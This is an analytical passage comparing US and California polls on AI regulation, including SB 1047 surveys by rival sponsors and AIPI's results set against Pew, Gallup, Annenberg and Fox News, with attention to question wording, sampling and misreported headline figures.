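The first poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), appears to be the one that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned. Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect in August 2024 that the Center co-sponsored the bill. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) presents a poll by Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, that the California Chamber of Commerce used against the bill. AIPI polled on its own in July and August. In September it wrote a questionnaire with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and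 published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. YouGov conducted its national poll that month for another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action.

| Sponsor | Pollster | Dates, 2024 | Sample | Wording | Support–oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | David Binder Research | May 18–22 | 800 likely voters, California | Tests and "reasonable safeguards" against catastrophe; no opposing case | 77–not published |
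| AIPI | AIPI | July 9 | 1,000 respondents, California | Both sides; opponents call supporters "fear mongering" | 59–20 |
| AIPI | AIPI | August 4–5 | 1,000 voters, California | Full question not in press release | 65–25 |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Bold Decision | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely voters, California | Fines for startups that defy "state bureaucrats"; no supporting case | 28–46 |
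| Economic Security Project Action | YouGov | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters, national | Almost identical to Binder's | 78–12 |
| AIPI and Dean Ball | AIPI | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely voters, California | Both sides, jointly written | 62–25 |

Binder and YouGov used nearly the same description and found nearly the same support, 77% and 78%, even though Binder reached Californians from the voter file by phone and online, while YouGov interviewed a national online panel four months later. By contrast, AIPI and Bold Decision both polled Californians online within eight days of each other, but AIPI found a 40-point lead for the bill and Bold Decision found an 18-point deficit. Wording is by far the most likely explanation for that difference.

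Bold Decision told respondents that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying state officials. Lovely pointed out that the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on training a model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill's text on penalties. The previous question had also primed respondents with the claim that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. Even so, only 46% opposed the bill, and 26% were neutral.

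The supporters' polls have a similar fault in the other direction. Economic Security Project Action and Binder described biological weapons and a failing power grid, then described safeguards that sounded reasonable and gave no reason to object to them, so few people would oppose them.

AIPI's July question, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute toplines, was fairer. It included opponents' worries about red tape, companies leaving the state, and harm to small and open-source developers. But the wording also described opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which makes the opponents sound dismissive. An unaffiliated Democratic strategist told Lovely that AIPI's wording "at least attempts to present balanced arguments", but acknowledged that one could dispute the choice of arguments.

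The poll with Ball addressed that dispute. Its question mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It also included a stronger version of the opponents' case, that the bill might concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which helps competition and safety research. Support was 62%, between AIPI's July and August results. So a slanted account of the opposition does not explain AIPI's earlier majorities, and Bold Decision's result seems to be due to the wording of its question.

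The joint poll does not show that support was firm. When asked whose arguments they agreed with more, respondents favored supporters by 54–28. After the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side and presented further arguments, the lead was 48–33. Agreement with supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats but barely changed among Republicans, from 46% to 47%. The named critics included the Democrats Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, and the named supporters included Elon Musk, so party loyalty may have played a part. A real campaign would have given voters many such cues.

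AIPI's July poll had already shown that some of the support for the bill was tentative. Although 59% supported the bill, only 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it, and 38% were unsure. Nearly half said a legislator's support for the bill would make no difference to their own vote.

Some of the variation may not come from the wording of the main question. According to the AI Policy Institute's August release, support for four provisions of the bill rose nine or ten points from July. Support for liability for catastrophic harm, for example, rose from 70% to 80%. Such an even rise in less than four weeks looks more like a change in the sample or the questionnaire than a change in opinion. Wiener also amended the bill substantially on August 15, removing a proposed Frontier Model Division, as Bustamante records, before Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The September polls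 therefore concerned a different version from the earlier ones. YouGov's also covered the whole country, not only California.

### From tables to headlines

A headline can be misleading even when the poll question is well worded. AIPI's first release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, differs in several places from the results that AI Impacts lists for the same July 2023 poll.

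At the top of the release, AIPI reported that 83% of voters believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, but a few lines later it gave 86%. The listed answers add up to 86%, with 28% saying "extremely likely", 25% "very likely" and 33% "somewhat likely". No combination of them gives 83%, but the AI Policy Institute home page still displayed that figure in November 2026. The cut-off matters more than the three-point error, because only 53% thought a catastrophe extremely or very likely, and "somewhat likely" is a mild answer to a question about what AI "could" do.

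AIPI did the same with its question on human extinction, reporting that 76% "believe artificial intelligence could eventually pose a threat" to the human race. The 76% were people who said they were concerned about such a threat, including the 33% of respondents who were "somewhat concerned".

The release also says that 72% prefer to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up, but no single question in the list gives that pair. In one question, 82% favored going "slowly and deliberately" and 8% favored speeding up. In another, 72% favored slowing down and 12% favored going faster. AIPI seems to have taken one number from each. This looks like carelessness, since either correct pair would have made the same point. Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* gave the 82% and 8% figures, while The Hill's *Majority of Americans are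 concerned about rapidly developing AI* gave 72%. The figures in AIPI's second release from that poll, *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes*, do match the list.

In *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wrote that support was "even higher" among Democrats, at 71%, and independents, at 51%, but 51% is lower than the overall figure of 59%. AIPI quoted its director on support "from across the political spectrum" but left out the Republican result on the bill, 44–33. It also described the sample as "voters", although the term in its toplines is "respondents".

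Other sponsors did something similar. YouGov's poll for Economic Security Project Action found 78% support for SB 1047, with 10% unsure. A second question, which listed no "not sure" option, asked whether Newsom should sign the bill, and 80% said he should. The group's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) led with the second result. Rosenblatt wrote that voters "express great concern" about the bill's effect on innovation and jobs, but none of his five published questions measured that concern.

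AIPI's June 2026 report is more careful with individual figures but still overstates results in its summaries. AIPI says the widest partisan gap in the study is 11 points, on export controls, but five policy questions in its toplines have wider gaps. One is a 17-point gap on banning stronger AI rather than leaving it unregulated (73% of Democrats, 56% of Republicans). According to a chart title, every oversight measure AIPI tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but a chart on the previous page shows 61% for government-led standards and 49% for international coordination. Most of the measures did have majority support among Republicans.

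AIPI reports the numbers on state laws accurately but summarizes them selectively. Half of respondents would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would not let states regulate AI at all. AIPI adds the first two groups together and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. An opponent of state regulation could instead add the first and last groups and report that 66% want states to give way to Congress, either now or once it passes a law.

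## How AIPI compares with Pew, Gallup, Rethink Priorities and university surveys

Several organizations polled randomly selected Americans about AI between May and July 2026, close to AIPI's June poll. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) uses data from Pew's American Trends Panel. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) is based on a yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on a panel survey by a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) covers a Fox News poll of registered voters.

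| Survey | Recruitment | Respondents | Fieldwork, 2026 | Weighting variables | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | Opt-in panels through Cint Exchange | 1,007 likely voters | June 10–11 | Gender, race, education, age, 2024 vote | AIPI |
| Pew | Random sample of addresses | 3,488 adults | June 22–28 | Include religion, volunteering and voter registration | Mainly the Pew Charitable Trusts |
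| Gallup and Bentley | Random phone numbers and addresses | 3,270 adults | May 4–11 | Census Bureau demographics | Gallup and Bentley University |
| Annenberg | Probability-based panel | 1,320 adults | June 16–July 19 | Age, sex, race, education, region | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Fox News | Random draw from a national voter file | 1,002 registered voters | May 15–18 | Age, race, education, area | Fox News |

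Gallup (2026) reports the dates and size of the Gallup survey, and Bentley-Gallup (2024) describes how Gallup recruits and weights its panel.

The research organization Rethink Priorities ran its main polls on AI in April and June 2023. Both were online surveys of about 2,400 people each. AI Impacts warns that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda and may publish selectively, and labels AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization".

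Universities also buy respondents from commercial suppliers. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) used the vendor Bovitz-Forthright to survey 2,519 adults in October 2025, and 48.6% of them considered AI very or extremely risky for society. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation used Cint, which AIPI also uses, for a 2025 survey, but published its response rate and the range of its weights.

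Randomly recruited samples still need weighting. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67, not far below the 1.8 inferred for AIPI, so Annenberg's 1,320 interviews are about as precise as a simple random sample of 790. Random recruitment also doesn't guarantee that people take part. In February 2026, 87% of the panelists Pew invited completed its survey, but Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts the cumulative response rate at 3% once refusals to join and dropouts are counted. Pew, like AIPI, has to assume that the people it reached resemble the people it did not. Unlike AIPI's samples, however, Pew's panel is closed to volunteers, and nobody can open multiple accounts on it.

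### Tests against known facts

Pollsters can test that assumption by asking questions to which the government already knows the answer. Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, gave one questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 adults in the summer of 2021. Three came from probability-based panels and three from opt-in suppliers, and all six received the same weighting. Mercer and Lau then compared the results with 28 official benchmarks on matters such as voting, health and employment. They averaged the errors like this:

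$$\text{average error}=\frac{1}{28}\sum_{k=1}^{28}\frac{1}{C_k}\sum_{c=1}^{C_k}\left|s_{kc}-b_{kc}\right|$$

Here $s_{kc}$ is the survey's percentage for answer $c$ to question $k$, $b_{kc}$ is the official figure, and $C_k$ is the number of possible answers. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average and the probability-based panels by 2.6. The least accurate of the six samples, off by 6.4 points, came from a marketplace that pools many panels, the kind of supplier AIPI uses. Mercer and Lau did not name the companies.

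The opt-in errors were largest among adults under 30 (an average of 11.2 points) and Hispanic adults (10.8), and averaged only 2.6 points among people 65 and older, according to Pew Research Center. Much of the error seems to come from bogus respondents who answer yes to everything. Government figures show that about 0.1% of adults received three or four of the benefits in the questionnaire, such as food stamps and workers' compensation, but 6% to 9% of the opt-in respondents claimed they had.

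Some of this is less worrying for AIPI because it polls voters. All three probability-based panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, because people who care about politics are more likely to join. Two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the true figure. Overrepresenting politically engaged people is also a smaller problem in a poll of voters than in a poll of all adults.

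AIPI's weighting on past vote helps less than it might appear to. If a sample contains too many Democrats and too few Republicans, by a share $\Delta$ in each case, and the parties differ by $g$ points on a question, the result is off by

$$\text{error}=\Delta\times g$$

The AI Policy Institute reports a partisan gap of two to six points on its main safety questions. A sample with a 10-point excess of Democrats would therefore move those results by at most 0.6 points. Weighting on past vote is useful for predicting elections, but it does little to correct errors on questions where Democrats and Republicans agree.

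Mercer and Lau tested survey answers about facts, such as employment and food stamps, that can be checked against official figures. No such figures exist for opinions about AI, so a six-point error on employment or food stamps does not imply the same error on questions about AI safety standards.

### Similar questions in 2023

AIPI's July 2023 poll overlapped with several others. The last column of this table leaves out people who were neutral, undecided or equally torn, because the polls offered different ways to avoid taking a side.

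| Question | Pollster and month, 2023 | Result | First answer among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned or excited | AIPI with YouGov, July | 62–21 | 75% |
| | Pew, summer | 52–10 | 84% |
| Extinction risk from AI should be a global priority (agree–disagree) | AIPI with YouGov, July | 70–11 | 86% |
| | Rethink Priorities, June | 59–26 | 69% |
| | YouGov, June | 55–18 | 75% |
| Six-month pause, after an argument for it | YouGov, early April | 69–13 | 84% |
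| Six-month pause | YouGov, mid-April | 58–23 | 72% |
| | YouGov, June | 56–20 | 74% |
| Pause on research, after arguments for and against | Rethink Priorities, April | 51–25 | 67% |
| Legally enforced pause on advanced research | AIPI with YouGov, July | 49–25 | 66% |

AIPI found more concern than Pew, but also twice as much excitement. Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, and 36% did. AIPI's middle answer was "neutral", which only 16% chose. Among people who chose either concerned or excited, a larger share of Pew's respondents were concerned. The pattern was the same in June 2026. AIPI found 56% concerned and 18% excited, and less than two weeks later Pew found 52% and 9%. AIPI had switched from YouGov to Cint by then, so the difference probably comes from the question, or from polling voters instead of all adults, rather than from either panel.

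AIPI's result on extinction risk does stand out. It was 15 points above YouGov's own, although both polls used YouGov's respondents and the same statement. AIPI interviewed voters rather than all adults, but that can't explain the whole gap. If voters made up 70% of the adults in YouGov's poll and 70% of those voters agreed, only 20% of the non-voters could have agreed, which is implausibly low. The other likely causes are the answer options and the earlier questions. AIPI's survey first asked about accidental catastrophe and threats to the human race, and respondents who had just considered those would be more likely to call reducing the risk of extinction a priority.

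Three of the four substantive answer options for AIPI's question about a threat to the human race expressed some degree of concern, which may help explain why 76% were counted as concerned. YouGov had asked its own question about AI causing human extinction twice that April and found 46% concerned both times.

On the pause question, by contrast, AIPI's 49% was the lowest of the five results, and close to what Rethink Priorities found after giving both sides of the argument. AIPI had asked about legal enforcement, a stronger measure than the one YouGov described. YouGov's figure fell by 11 points within about a week, after it revised some of its questions. AIPI's polls therefore did not consistently produce more alarming results than other organizations' polls, and AIPI's wording could make results more or less alarming.

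Wording does not explain every difference. In January 2023, Monmouth University telephoned 805 people and asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs; 55% were in favor and 41% opposed. Rethink Priorities made the same comparison in an online poll that April and found 70% in favor and 21% opposed. The interview method, the sample or three months of news about chatbots could explain the gap. When AIPI asked about a federal agency in July, 56% were in favor and 14% opposed. Support was almost the same as in Monmouth's poll, but AIPI's lead was larger, largely because 30% of its respondents took neither side, compared with 4% of Monmouth's.

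### Concern and regulation in 2025 and 2026

The best review of this field is *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), by Dreksler, Law and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. They found that people generally support careful management and regulation of AI but have low to middling trust in companies and governments to provide it. Views of AI itself were mixed, perhaps leaning towards concern. They also drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies and concluded that the field lacked high-quality tracking studies and made too little use of validated measures.

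Changes in AIPI's methods make it harder to track opinion through its polls. Its figure for concern fell from 62% in July 2023 to 56% in June 2026, slightly more than chance would explain, but AIPI had changed its supplier and its definition of a voter in between. Pew has asked the same question since 2021, and its figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026.

Opinion of AI has worsened on other measures. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, while 9% said it does more good than harm. Annenberg found that 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 18% expected a positive one. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults, also reported more concern than excitement.

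AIPI's central finding, that large majorities prefer safety rules to a hands-off approach, has close matches in random samples.

| Survey | Choice | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2026 | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78–8 | 82% | 77% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it fast with fewer rules | 80–9 | 88% | 79% |
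| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public or promote innovation | 80–19 | 83% | 77% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little or too much to regulate AI | 68–8 | 80% | 58% |

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports the Gallup result, which is from a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project. The result strongly supports AIPI's figure because the question mentioned a drawback, slower development. The Fox News poll comes closest to AIPI's population because it sampled registered voters at random. In a survey that YouGov designed itself in spring 2026, 75% wanted AI to be more regulated, including 48% who wanted it much more regulated. However, none of these questions describes an actual law, and Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

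AIPI's claim that partisan differences are "negligible" holds for the general choices but not for Annenberg's question, where the parties were 22 points apart. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done so far, which gives Democrats a chance to criticize a Republican administration. Even so, most Republicans said the government had done too little.

Other surveys give less support to AIPI's findings about who should be in charge. When AIPI made people choose, 62% preferred government-led standards and 24% company-led ones. Gallup let people choose more than one answer, and 54% wanted the government to make rules while 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set. In a Fox News poll, 51% assigned a great deal of responsibility to the federal government and 54% to the technology industry. Many people evidently want both, but AIPI's question did not allow that answer. For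 safety tests, more of Gallup's respondents chose independent experts (72%) than the government (48%).

Public support for AI regulation also coexists with doubt about the government's ability to regulate it. In February 2026, 67% of adults told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

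The results on data centers are harder to reconcile. AIPI found voters willing to allow a local data center with AI guardrails, by 47% to 38%. Annenberg asked whether people would support or oppose new data centers in their area, without mentioning guardrails, and 61% were opposed and 14% in favor. That level of opposition is much closer to the 57% who favored a ban when AIPI's alternative was a data center without AI-specific rules. A company proposing a real data center might not offer the guardrails AIPI described. Opposition was also rising quickly. Annenberg had found 49% opposed in February and March, and it interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times, so the rise can't be due to a change in the sample.

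Some of AIPI's most striking results have no equivalent in these surveys, so the only evidence for them comes from AIPI's own samples and question wording. These results include the 86% who favor an off switch and the 82% who would stop companies from building AI smarter than humans until they can control it.

### Young and old

AIPI describes age as the widest demographic split in its June poll. Results from other surveys differ on whether opinion splits by age and, if so, in which direction.

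| Survey and answer, 2026 | Youngest group | 65 and older |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI: more concerned than excited | 41% (ages 18–34) | 73% |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 55% (18–29) | 59% |
| Annenberg: AI's impact on the country will be negative | 47% (18–29) | 30% |
| Annenberg: too little regulation | 74% (18–29) | 70% |
| Fox News: regulation is urgent | 69% (under 30) | 84% |
| Fox News: protect the public before promoting innovation | 66% (under 30) | 88% |

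None of the other pollsters found the same relationship between age and concern as AIPI. Pew found almost no difference between the youngest and oldest groups, and both Annenberg and Gallup found young adults more negative than average. Fox News, like AIPI, found that older people were more supportive of regulation. AIPI and Fox News interviewed voters and the others interviewed all adults, so young people who vote may feel differently about AI from those who don't.

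Bogus respondents, who often claim to be young, may also have lowered the figure for AIPI's youngest group. Someone clicking at random on AIPI's question would choose one of the two "concerned" answers a third of the time. But if the true figure were Pew's 55%, about two-thirds of the group would have to be clicking at random to produce AIPI's 41%, so bogus answers can't be the main explanation. AIPI's broader age bracket and different wording may account for some of the rest. AIPI's 32-point gap is a poor guide to how American adults differ by age.

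### How much voters care

People can favor a policy by a wide margin and still give it little thought. In the AI Policy Institute's May 3 poll, probably from 2024, 37% called AI regulation extremely important and another 37% called it somewhat important. In the Fox News poll, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Both polls asked respondents about AI regulation directly rather than asking them to name issues themselves.

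Each month, Gallup asks respondents to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Gallup (2026) describes the July round as telephone interviews with a random sample of 1,200 adults. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that from March to September 2026, no more than 1% in any month gave an answer classed as "advancement of computers/technology", the closest category to AI. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

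Rethink Priorities found something similar in April 2023 when it asked people how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI. Only 8% worried a lot or nearly all the time, and 71% worried a little or not at all. A month earlier, the polling firm Public First had asked how worried people were about seven possible dangers over the next 50 years, and AI ranked sixth.

Gallup asks people for their top concern, but an issue can influence votes even if few people name it. Abortion also scored 1% in September 2026, and guns scored less. Among AIPI's respondents, 74% predict that AI will become a more important political issue.
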